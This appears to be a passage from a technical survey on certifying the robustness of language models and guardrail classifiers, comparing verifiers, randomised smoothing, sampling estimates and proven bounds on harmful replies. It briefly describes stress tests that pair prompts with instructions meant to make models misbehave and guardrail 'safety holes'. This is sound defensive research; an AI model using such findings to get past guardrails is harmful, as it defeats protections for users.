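Verifiers can already relax a ReLU. Replacing it with a lower bounding line of slope α, where α is between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a weighted average of the two planes. In the example, α = 0 and α = 1 both give an upper bound of 4 on the product. At α = 0.5, the bound is q + k, which always equals 2.

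One version of the method uses a simple rule to pick 0 or 1 for each product. The other uses gradient descent to search for good values and stops when the lower bound on the margin becomes positive.

Liu and colleagues tested both on classifiers of film and Yelp reviews. They used models with one, two, three and six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Judging by its layer sizes, the six-layer model has about 9 million weights, excluding its word vectors. In each region, one word's vector could move within an ℓ₁ ball while the other words stayed fixed.

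The gains over the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues grew with depth. The certified radii were about the same for a one-layer model, but for a six-layer model they were up to 1.8 times as large with the rule and up to 3.6 times as large with the search. The improvement reached about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. Finding the largest certified radius for a film review on the six-layer model took 11 seconds with the 2020 method, 13 with the rule and 974 with the search.

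These ratios are the best cases, and a supplementary test suggests that typical gains can be much smaller. On the three-layer film model with a fixed radius, the search improved the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax bound from other researchers improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with DeepT, so their results don't show which certifies larger radii.

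Even a small word change can be large in ℓ₁ distance. If replacing a word with a synonym moved each of 512 coordinates by 0.01, the ℓ₁ distance would be 5.12 but the ℓ∞ distance only 0.01. Liu and colleagues do not report how many real words lie within their certified radii, and they acknowledge that a ball of that size may contain few. They suggest combining their verifier with the boxes that Casadio and colleagues draw around real alterations.

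### A certificate for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a larger model, the full GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The paper checks whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of the input. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, too many to analyse individually, so the method uses the derivatives of the highest-scoring tokens' scores to build a zonotope for those tokens and applies a cruder bound to the rest.

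The method certified 40% of 50 test inputs at a radius of 0.002. But its soundness depends on a safety multiplier that widens the bounds, and the evidence for the multiplier comes from tests. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54% but apparently gave some false certificates. With a multiplier of 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 150 checks on GPT-2.

Those checks used the same 50 inputs at three radii. Even if the tests detect every false certificate, finding none among 50 independent inputs only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of inputs would have one. This is good evidence that the bounds are usually valid, but it doesn't prove that they are sound.

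### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing allows certification without analysing the inside of the model. It builds a new classifier that runs the original model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote, and the certificate applies to this new classifier. An attacker who changes a few words affects only some of the copies, so the attack cannot overturn a large enough majority.

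The procedure is easiest to follow when each copy keeps a few randomly chosen words and hides the others:

1. Take a text of n words and choose s positions at random. Keep those words and hide the rest.
2. Repeat this many times, run the model on every copy, and count the labels.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit on the share of all possible copies that get the winning label.
4. Work out how many copies an attacker could affect by changing d words, and find the largest d for which the majority is still safe.

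Suppose the text has ten words and each copy keeps two, which gives 45 possible copies. If an attacker changes one word, 36 copies don't contain it, so at most 9 of the 45, or 20%, can receive a different label. If the attacker changes two words, 28 copies contain neither, so at most 17, or about 38%, can receive a different label.

Suppose the model labels 870 of 1,000 random copies "positive". The true share of positive labels is at least about 85%, with 95% confidence. Changing one word can reduce it to 65% at worst, which is still a majority. Changing two could reduce it to 47%, so the prediction is certified against only one word change.

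The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model. *CluCERT* gives an example where changing "thoughtful" to "polite" in a sentence about an airline can flip a language model's label. The vote might stay "positive" for both sentences, but that wouldn't protect a company that runs the model once on each message. To benefit, the company would have to deploy the vote and pay for perhaps a thousand runs per message.

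The confidence level applies to each text separately. At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 could be wrong because of an unlucky sample. Casadio and colleagues say such methods usually have an error probability of 0.01%, but the settings they list allow between 0.1% and 5%.

The earliest smoothing method in their survey is SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020. It alters copies of a text by substituting words instead of hiding them. The survey lists its settings as 5,000 copies per text and 99% confidence, on a transformer with around 100 million parameters. Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models that a company offers through an interface without releasing the weights.

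### How far to trust the certified word counts

*CluCERT* reports results for ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The CluCERT method replaces the hidden words with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. The table gives the average certified number of word changes over 2,000 examples from each dataset. RanMASK, an earlier method, leaves the words hidden.

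| Task | RanMASK | *CluCERT* without grouping | *CluCERT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

The certified number varies widely around its average. For film reviews, the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so many sentences probably have a certified number of 0 or 1.

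The counts also refer to a shortened text. Before making copies, *CluCERT* uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only the top ones. An attacker's single edit to the original message could change the ranking and so replace several words in the shortened version. The certificate doesn't bound this effect.

The proof has more serious gaps. It assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the words that differ between them are hidden. That is true if a blank marker replaces each hidden word. But *CluCERT* looks up synonyms of the hidden word, and "thoughtful" and "polite" have different synonyms, so the copies can differ even when the changed word is hidden.

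The method also multiplies the share of affected copies by a factor γ, meant to be the highest possible chance that an affected copy changes its label. This maximum is hard to compute, so *CluCERT* uses the vote share of the unaltered text instead, which relies on an independence assumption. In the ten-word example, γ would be about 0.85. Two changed words would then lower the vote by 32 points instead of 38, leaving 53%, so the number of certified word changes would rise from one to two only because of the approximation.

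Grouping the copies causes another problem. The proof limits how much the vote can change when every copy counts. An attack might change which group is largest, and *CluCERT* doesn't prove a limit for that case.

The reported numbers are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as guarantees, but the method seems to help against real attacks. With Vicuna as the model, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of film reviews, compared with 52.3% under RanMASK.

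### Estimating how often a label changes

Other researchers estimate robustness without claiming to certify it. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimate the share of altered inputs that keep their label, whereas robustness usually means that all of them do. Their method, RoMA, samples up to 1,000 alterations of a text and fits a normal distribution to the model's confidence scores, transforming the scores first if necessary.

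On networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA's estimates were within about one percentage point of the true figure. The researchers also applied it to two versions of BERT with 110 million parameters, replacing words in film reviews with close neighbours. On average, one version kept the correct label for 97.18% of the altered sentences and the other for 96.60%. The scores fitted a normal distribution for 82% and 75% of the sentences, respectively, so the estimate is less reliable for the rest.

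A model can score 97% and still have no robustness in the strict sense. If 30 of a sentence's 1,000 variants get the wrong label, random typos will seldom produce one of them, but an attacker can search until they find one. The score is therefore much more useful for predicting accidental errors than deliberate ones.

For typos, the scores did not fit a normal distribution even after the transformation, so Levy and colleagues tried every single-letter replacement in all 1,821 test sentences. They found that 94.61% and 93.84% of the altered sentences kept their label. This check could have proved robustness for the original model without an embedding gap or relaxation, because a model that keeps its label under every replacement in a sentence is robust to that kind of typo in that sentence. A sentence with 100 letters has only 2,500 such variants. But they report the average share of variants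 that kept their label, not the percentage of sentences for which every variant did.

### Bounds on what a model writes

A language model usually generates a reply by randomly sampling one token at a time, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply once and a harmful one the next time. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute proven limits on the probability that the reply to a given prompt obeys a rule. The rule can be any fixed program that reads a complete reply and returns yes or no.

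Their verifier builds a tree of possible replies. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When a reply is complete, it applies the rule. At any point,

probability of obeying replies found ≤ P ≤ 1 − probability of violating replies found.

If the obeying replies found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the violating ones 0.12, P lies between 0.70 and 0.88. The remaining 0.18 belongs to replies the verifier has not yet resolved. Stopping early gives a wider but still valid interval.

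Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three rules, which forbid replies that reveal an email address from a leaked collection, contain insecure code, or are toxic. They called a prompt risky if they proved that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, and safe if they proved that it does so at most 10% of the time.

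On the toxicity rule, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts, safe on 1 and undecided on 20. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. Ordinary sampling with the same budget proved Llama risky on only 34 prompts, largely because it kept drawing repeated replies or replies with very low probability. Each prompt took about two minutes.

The researchers combined each request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the high failure rates don't describe everyday use. In the toxicity tests, a separate classifier served as the rule, and the proven probability includes any labeling mistakes it makes. Replies were limited to 16 tokens in the email test and 32 in the others, because the tree grows rapidly with length.

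Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree for harmful replies of up to 128 tokens. They steer the search with a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with harmful text. They add up the probabilities of only the harmful replies they find, so the total is a proven lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply. A poor direction makes the search less productive, but the bound still holds.

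For one prompt to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ after about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave an upper limit of 5.2% with 95% confidence, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The method can prove that a harmful reply is possible, but not that one is rare. The lower bound also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. It fell to 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹ when the temperature was 0.2 instead of 1.

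Both methods fix the prompt and vary only the reply, so neither proves robustness over a region of inputs. A designer could use BEAVER to bound the chance that a chatbot discloses that it is an AI when asked "Are you a robot?", but "r u a robot" would need a separate run.

To extend their results to many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 email prompts at random from a large set of combinations. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations were risky for every model. Each verdict is proven, but the extension to the whole set is statistical and covers only prompts drawn in the same way.

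For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the researchers treated the reasoning as part of the prompt. In the code test, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning obeyed the rule. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, the final answer still broke the rule more than 10% of the time, which a check of the reasoning alone would have missed.

### The routes compared

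| Route | Inputs covered | Property | Strength | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (Casadio and colleagues) | a box of sentence vectors | one label | proof | about 4,000 parameters |
| Whole transformer (Liu and colleagues) | an ℓ₁ ball around one word's vector | one label | proof | about 9 million weights, plus word vectors |
| GPT-2 (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*) | a small neighbourhood of one input | same next token | bounds checked by tests | 124 million parameters |
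| Smoothing (*CluCERT*) | shortened texts with up to d changed words | one label from a vote | nominal 95% confidence, with gaps in the proof | ChatGPT-3.5, size undisclosed |
| Sampling (Levy and colleagues) | random word changes or typos | share that keep the label | estimate | 110 million parameters |
| Reply tree (Wadhwa and colleagues) | one prompt | chance that the reply obeys a rule | proven interval | 70 billion parameters |
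| Guided reply tree (Nazeri and colleagues) | one prompt | chance of a harmful reply | proven lower bound, statistical upper bound | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters |

The largest models appear where the method only has to run the model, without passing bounds through its layers.

The chatbot's encoder may still be close to what verifiers can handle. About half of Sentence-BERT's 22 million parameters are word vectors, which a verifier can look up. The other half form six layers with roughly as many weights as the largest model that Liu and colleagues verified. However, their six-layer model used a simplified normalisation step and ReLU units. Sentence-BERT uses standard normalisation and a smoother function, and a verifier would need good bounds for both. It would also have to certify a radius large enough to include real words.

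## Verified regions inside guardrail classifiers

A developer can avoid bounding a transformer by defining the region on the last hidden vector the model computes before classifying a text. Kezins and colleagues did this for three guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to and from a language model for harmful content. They trained the classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on toxic texts. Their proofs cover only the final layer, or head, which has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden vector plus a constant. Llama's hidden vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the verified part of this 8-billion-parameter classifier has 4,097 parameters, slightly fewer than the robot classifier has.

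### A proof from one corner

The head turns a hidden vector x into a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(z), where z = w·x + b and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The classifier flags a text if f(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Because σ always rises with z, this is the same as requiring z > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.5 the cutoff on z is 0, and for τ = 0.8 it is about 1.39.

To define the region, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew the smallest box around their hidden vectors, after rotating the data as Casadio and colleagues do. They rotated the head's weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged. The property is that the classifier flags every point in the box. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the box in coordinate i, the lowest z in the box is

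z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

This is interval bound propagation applied to a single weighted sum. The sum is smallest at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. No later layer loosens the bound, so the answer is exact and the check never returns "unknown". It takes a couple of multiplications per coordinate.

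The researchers also drew several smaller boxes for each classifier. They grouped the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups without the number of groups being set in advance. They checked both kinds of region for all three classifiers at two thresholds and found a counterexample in all 12 checks.

### A failing corner with no failing text

Kezins and colleagues call these counterexamples safety holes. But as with the boxes for word substitutions, a box can fail even if the classifier flags every text used to draw it.

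The convex hull of the same vectors behaves differently. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of the data points x₁, …, x_N, with weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and sum to 1. Because z is linear,

z(Σ λᵢxᵢ) = Σ λᵢ z(xᵢ) ≥ the smallest z(xᵢ).

The lowest score in the hull is therefore the lowest score of any data point, so a developer can verify the whole hull with ordinary testing, just by running the classifier on the 10,000 texts.

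The smallest box around a set of texts can contain corners that lie outside their convex hull, and the classifier may not flag those corners. Suppose four texts have vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the classifier flags a text when z = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 is above 0. The four values of z are 4.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so the classifier flags all four texts and every point of their hull. The smallest box runs from −2 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second. At its corner (−2, −1), z is −0.5, so the verifier reports a counterexample. Rotating the box to align with the data doesn't help here, because the data already line up with the axes.

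The gap between the corner and the data grows with the number of coordinates. As a rough model, suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and all contribute equally to the score. A box around 10,000 points would then extend nearly 4 standard deviations from the centre in each coordinate. With 768 coordinates, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, the worst corner would score more than 100 standard deviations below the average text, while the lowest-scoring text would be only about 4 below. A classifier could therefore flag every text by a wide margin and still fail this check. Real coordinates don't contribute equally, which narrows the gap, but a counterexample at the corner is still weak evidence against a classifier.

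In the small example, the property holds over a rounder region, the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1, which contains all four points and has a lowest z of 2.5 − √5, or about 0.26. The minimum of a linear score over an ellipsoid also has a simple formula. In the 768-coordinate model, however, an ellipsoid around all the texts would still include points that score about 30 standard deviations below the average.

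The failing corner may not correspond to any text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, show that, as with sentence embeddings, almost every point in the space of hidden vectors is a "hole" that no prompt reaches. A counterexample in a hole would still matter if some text's vector were close to it, because the score changes gradually. The verdict alone doesn't show how close the nearest text is.

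In models of the GPT-2 and Llama type, a final vector that comes from a text identifies that text in principle. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors in these models, although the paper's recovery algorithm needs the hidden vectors at every position. Kezins and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they call it "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample back into text because one vector compresses the whole message. If the counterexample is a corner that no text produces, however, there is no text to recover.

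### Which texts the boxes contain

Checking only the hull would avoid the empty corners, but a hull contains very few new examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) represented images as vectors from a trained network, kept 30 of the 512 coordinates, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. The hull contained 14% of the test images for handwritten digits, 0% for a set of small colour photographs and 1% for ImageNet, even though the ImageNet hull enclosed a million training images.

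Boxes contain more, and Kezins and colleagues measured how much by drawing them around 9,900 toxic texts and testing them on the other 100, along with 100 benign ones. A single box contained 83% of the new toxic texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28% and lowered GPT-2's to about 61%.

The researchers attribute Llama's low figure to the larger model spreading its representations of harm over a wide area, but the number of coordinates may explain much of it. By the estimate used earlier for rewordings, a new vector has a 9,899/9,901 chance of falling within the range of 9,900 others in any one coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, it would fall within all 768 ranges about 86% of the time and within all 4,096 about 44% of the time. The rotation could reduce Llama's figure further, because it selects directions in which those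 particular 9,900 texts vary little.

The boxes also contain benign texts, which the classifier should not flag. Kezins and colleagues report a precision of 56% for GPT-2's single box. Under the usual definition of precision, about 65 of the 100 benign texts were inside. (As they word it, precision is the share of benign texts left out, which would put 44 inside.) At its standard threshold, GPT-2 wrongly flagged 25 benign texts. If both tests used the same 100, as seems likely, then under either definition at least 19 benign texts were inside the box and correctly scored below the threshold, which would make the property false.

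Some of the texts that define the box may have doubtful labels too. They come from the *ToxiGen* dataset (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which was produced by prompting GPT-3 with examples of toxic or benign statements. Each new statement took its label from the prompt. When people checked a sample made with ordinary text generation, they confirmed 95.2% of the benign labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. The guardrail study's labels may be more reliable, since its examples suggest that it classified the prompt together with the reply, and the toxic prompts are themselves hateful. But the property is false if even one of the 10,000 texts is benign and the classifier scores it correctly.

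### The texts that the classifiers missed

Kezins and colleagues defend their verdicts against the objection about empty corners by running the classifiers on the 10,000 construction texts, some of which received very low scores.

| Classifier | Standard threshold | Lower threshold | Lowest score of a construction text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
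| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |

The standard threshold best balances toxic texts caught against benign texts flagged. The lower threshold is the lowest score among the 100 toxic texts in the test set, so the classifier catches all 100. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

These scores are better evidence than the corner that the property is false. The single box contains every text used to construct it, so one unflagged text is enough to disprove the property without computing z_min. Both low-scoring examples printed in the paper contain hateful statements, so at least some of the misses are real.

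However, the misses came from testing the classifiers on known texts. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the test set, so only the larger test revealed its failures. BERT and GPT-2 had already missed 14 and 15 of those 100. The results therefore give little support to the claim that verification exposed weaknesses in classifiers that had done well in tests. It would be more informative to know how many construction texts fall below each threshold, which the paper does not report, and to check their labels.

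### Gaussian mixtures

The second method replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Kezins and colleagues model the hidden vectors of toxic texts as a mixture of K bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σ_c π_c N(x; μ_c, Σ_c).

Component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A weighted sum of normally distributed coordinates that vary together in this way is itself normally distributed. In component c, z therefore has mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is

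P = Σ_c π_c [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − (w·μ_c + b)) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose two components have equal weight, with mean scores of 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. At τ = 0.5, the classifier flags 69% of the first component and 99.9% of the second, so P is about 85%.

The table compares this coverage with the results on the 100 toxic and 100 benign test texts.

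| Classifier and threshold | Mixture coverage | Toxic texts caught | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| Llama, 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT, 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |

At the standard thresholds, GPT-2 has the highest coverage, although it caught the fewest toxic texts and flagged the most benign ones. Lowering the threshold raises BERT's coverage from 55% to 100%, but BERT then flags 59 of the 100 benign texts. The 100% figure must be rounded up, because a normal distribution has some probability below any threshold, and one of BERT's construction texts scored 0.070.

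The formula is exact for the mixture, but real texts may be distributed differently. BERT's mixture has only one component, so its coverage depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Suppose nine texts have z = 1 and a tenth has z = −8. With a cutoff of 0, the classifier catches 90% of them. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so a fitted normal distribution would give coverage of only 51%. A similar skew could explain why BERT's coverage is so far below the 86 texts it caught.

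For Llama, 10,000 texts were too few to fit a full covariance matrix with 4,096 rows, so the researchers assumed that the coordinates within each component vary independently. They warn that this may understate the spread, but it can also overstate it. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and weight 1, the assumption gives their sum a variance of 2, but the true variance is 3.8 if their correlation is 0.9 and 0.2 if it is −0.9.

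A developer can calculate coverage without the large matrix by computing z for all 10,000 texts, then either fitting the mixture to those values or counting how many exceed the cutoff. If the texts were a random sample of the toxic messages that matter, the count would estimate the true share to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, bound how much certified accuracy can fall when a certificate for a Gaussian mixture is applied to real data. They study image classifiers and measure the mismatch between the real hidden vectors and the mixture by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the divergence is at most ε, certified accuracy on the real vectors is at most √(ε/2) lower than on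 the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 could lower it by up to 10 percentage points. The same inequality would apply to the share of toxic texts that a guardrail flags, but Kezins and colleagues do not report the divergence.

### The case for checking only the head

Kezins and colleagues argue that their method makes safety checks on guardrails reproducible without changing the deployed classifier. Training and verifying all three classifiers took only about four hours of GPU time. They also state that the method proves nothing about the transformer below the head or about kinds of harm missing from the construction texts, such as privacy violations.

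For a single new message, however, a verified region adds nothing to the classifier's answer. To check whether the message is in the region, the developer has to compute its hidden vector, and one more weighted sum then gives the message's score. A region in hidden space is useful only if it represents messages that nobody has tested. The 23% and 83% figures measure this.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define a region by which hidden units are active, and report verifying regions that contain 84% of a set of handwritten digits. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, draw boxes around clusters of hidden vectors for each class and use them to monitor a running classifier. The monitor warns that a new input is unfamiliar if its hidden vector falls outside the boxes for its predicted class. They point out that a vector inside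 a box may still belong to another class, so the monitor doesn't treat the box as a guarantee. The monitor does need boxes that contain most ordinary inputs, and with Llama's single box it would have warned about 77 of the 100 new toxic texts.

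## Why verifiability figures are hard to compare across studies

Some "verified" figures count only proofs that the property holds, while others also count counterexamples. Two very different results could therefore both be reported as "83% verified". Marabou proved the property for 83.48% of the medical boxes built from repeated characters. In the 2026 competition, CORA settled 83.1% of the text boxes, but it proved the property for only 23.9% of the boxes, and its other answers were counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues include counterexamples in their overall count of "instances verified" but count only proofs in the "verified" column of their tables for single benchmarks.

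Casadio and colleagues define a narrower comparison, in which one network is more verifiable than another if the verifier verifies a larger share of the same regions for it. Different studies seldom use the same regions, and they usually also differ in the verifier, the embedding and the data.

### Several percentages from one run

Researchers can calculate several percentages from the counts of proved, refuted and open regions. The table shows these percentages for four tools on safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark. One of the tools, SobolBox, looks for failures by sampling points and then searching near the most promising ones.

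| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Open | Proved, of all | Proved, of settled | Settled | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 100% | 38.7% |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 183 | 23.9% | 28.8% | 83.1% | 40.8% |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 | 14.9% | 19.6% | 76.2% | 38.7% |
| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 877 | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 81.2% |

Because α,β-CROWN settled every box, we know the property holds on 38.7% of them. A sound tool's share of proofs among all boxes can't exceed that figure. Its share among settled boxes can be too high or too low, depending on whether the tool finds proofs or counterexamples more easily. "Not refuted" counts a timeout as a success, so a weak search for counterexamples raises it. SobolBox proved nothing, but it has the highest figure in that column because it found the fewest counterexamples of the four.

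### Five figures for one network

Casadio and colleagues' results for one medical classifier, on regions drawn around the same Polyjuice rewordings, range from 29% to 88%.

| Verifier | Region | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | boxes | 29.10% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| ERAN | boxes | 57.36% |
| Marabou | boxes | 82.24% |
| α,β-CROWN | boxes | 88.41% |

If α,β-CROWN made no errors, at most 12% of the boxes can contain a failure, so CORA's low figure is mainly due to the limits of CORA rather than failures of the classifier.

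CORA's gain of 27 points from using zonotopes has two possible causes. A zonotope may contain no failure even though the box around the same sentences does, or it may be easier for CORA to bound. Failures in the boxes can explain at most 12 of the 27 points. For the remaining 15 or more points, the classifier was robust on the box too, but CORA's bounds were too loose to prove it.

Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete for this kind of network, so with unlimited time they would give the same result on every box. Unless one returned a wrong result, the gap of 6 points, or about 61 of the 989 boxes, comes from their speed and time limits. α,β-CROWN verified more boxes in this comparison, although Casadio and colleagues write in their survey that Marabou achieves higher verifiability because its algorithm is more precise.

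The choice of tool can change a verifiability figure more than the network's training does. On these boxes, Marabou's figures for differently trained networks ranged from 38.22% to 82.24%, a spread of 44 points, while different tools' figures for a single network spanned 59 points. Someone comparing a study that used CORA with one that used α,β-CROWN could easily mistake a better verifier for a more robust network.

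Changing the verifier can reverse the ranking of two networks. On the same boxes, ERAN verified more for the network trained inside cubes, while Marabou verified more for the one trained inside the boxes. A gap between two networks' verifiability figures is good evidence of a difference between them only if the verifier proves or disproves robustness in nearly every region for both.

### Regions, embeddings and data

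The selection of regions can change the figure even when the network and the tool stay the same. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 robustness properties for the six image classifiers described earlier, but 63% of the 60 that the competition took from that set. Three in ten of those 60 had already timed out at 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed an average of six minutes per property.

A study could raise its verifiability figure by adding regions that are easy to verify. With ordinary training, the verifier ERAN verified 50.09% of the medical Polyjuice boxes and 97.86% of the small cubes around the same sentences. Pooling the two sets would give 74%, although the small cubes contained almost none of the altered sentences.

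The size of the region can affect verifiability more than any other choice. When the cubes were ten times as wide, ERAN's verifiability fell from 97.86% to 5.00%. Even the same ε can be much more demanding in a space with more coordinates. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of m coordinates, each with a weight of size 1/√m. Moving every coordinate by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin by ε√m. For ε = 0.05, the drop is 0.27 in the 30 dimensions of the medical classifier, but 0.98 in the 384 dimensions of the original Sentence-BERT vectors.

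The embedding and the dataset also affect the figure. For adversarially trained networks, Marabou verified 70.61% of the medical boxes under Sentence-BERT but only 24.92% under the larger GPT-based embedding. It verified 15.92% of the robot question boxes under Sentence-BERT. The datasets in Casadio and colleagues' survey have between 2 and 50 classes. With 50 classes, the verifier has to rule out 49 wrong labels at every point, instead of the single wrong label in a two-class dataset.

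Using the same dataset removes only some of these differences. Of the 16 earlier text studies in the survey, eight used the IMDB film reviews. Three of these give deterministic proofs and five give probabilistic guarantees, and their networks range from about 10⁵ to 10⁸ parameters. Their regions also differ, and Casadio and colleagues note that earlier work does not report how many new sentences its verified regions contain.

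### Time limits, hardware and versions

A shorter time limit leaves more regions undecided, and how many depends on the machine. Starting the program can also use up part of the limit. In the 2026 competition, ACT took 10.9 seconds to start and CORA took 1.0. With safeNLP's limit of 20 seconds per box, ACT would have used more than half its time starting up. The organisers therefore measured each tool's start-up time and adjusted its limits, which other studies may not do.

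Teams could choose between equally priced cloud machines, some with a GPU and one with more CPU power. In 2025, PyRAT ran without a GPU and proved 331 text boxes, about 76% as many as α,β-CROWN. In 2026, it ran with a GPU and proved 93% as many as α,β-CROWN. PyRAT's software had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the hardware.

To make its results reproducible, a study has to report the verifier's version and settings as well as its name, since a newer version can do worse. CORA, for example, fell from 78% in 2025 to 62% in 2026 by the same measure.

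### Proofs and statistical guarantees

An unsound tool can report the highest figure. In 2025, the organisers credited SobolBox with 795 proofs on safeNLP, compared with 433 for α,β-CROWN. SobolBox reports a proof if the range of outputs found by its search contains no failure, but the network's true range may be wider. Ladner and colleagues quote its developer, who describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

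The 2025 totals contradict each other. The organisers credited SobolBox with 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 647 counterexamples, but there were only 1,080 boxes, so at least 362 counted as both proved and refuted.

Kaulen and colleagues also scored the tools under a second rule, which allowed an error of one millionth when checking a counterexample. Under that rule, SobolBox's credited proofs fell to 413 and its penalties rose from 21 to 403, even though its answers were the same. In 2026, SobolBox reported no proofs on these boxes.

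A similar reversal occurred on a benchmark of 200 image properties. NNV came first with 190 proofs, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN, but under the second rule 19 of the 190 counted as errors and NNV's score fell to zero. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may have produced these results.

Randomised smoothing has openly statistical guarantees, but its figures depend on how many copies of each text the researchers sample. The smoothing studies in Casadio and colleagues' survey used between 5,000 and 30,050. In the ten-word example given earlier, each copy keeps two words, and changing two words can affect up to 38% of the copies. Suppose that 90% of the sampled copies get the winning label:

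- With 1,000 copies, the lower confidence limit is about 88.3%. Two changed words could reduce it to 50.5%, which is still a majority, so the certificate covers two changes.
- With 100 copies, the limit is about 84%. Two changed words could reduce it to 46%, so the certificate covers only one change.

The second certificate is weaker only because the sample is smaller.

### Certified accuracy, certified radius and attack success

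Studies also report robustness measures that sound like verifiability but are different quantities. The table gives several measures for one image classifier, which α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 small colour photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct, of all images | 83.54% |
| Certified accuracy: correct and proved, of all images | 66.04% |
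| Verifiability: proved, of correctly classified images | 79.1% |
| Attack success: counterexample found, of correctly classified images | 13.1% |
| Open: timed out, of correctly classified images | 7.9% |

Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy, the certified accuracy and the number of timeouts. The other figures can be calculated from these, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample and shouldn't time out.

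Multiplying the 79.1% by the accuracy gives the certified accuracy, but only because each region surrounds a correctly classified test image. Casadio and colleagues draw their boxes around positive training sentences, so multiplying their verifiability by test accuracy would not give the share of test questions that are classified correctly and verified.

Attack success and verifiability don't add up to 100% unless the verifier proves or disproves robustness in every region. The image classifier might seem 86.9% robust from the attack result alone but 79.1% robust from the proofs alone, and the true figure lies between them. For text, the success rate of an attack inside a box of sentence vectors also isn't comparable with TextBugger's, because TextBugger has to produce actual text.

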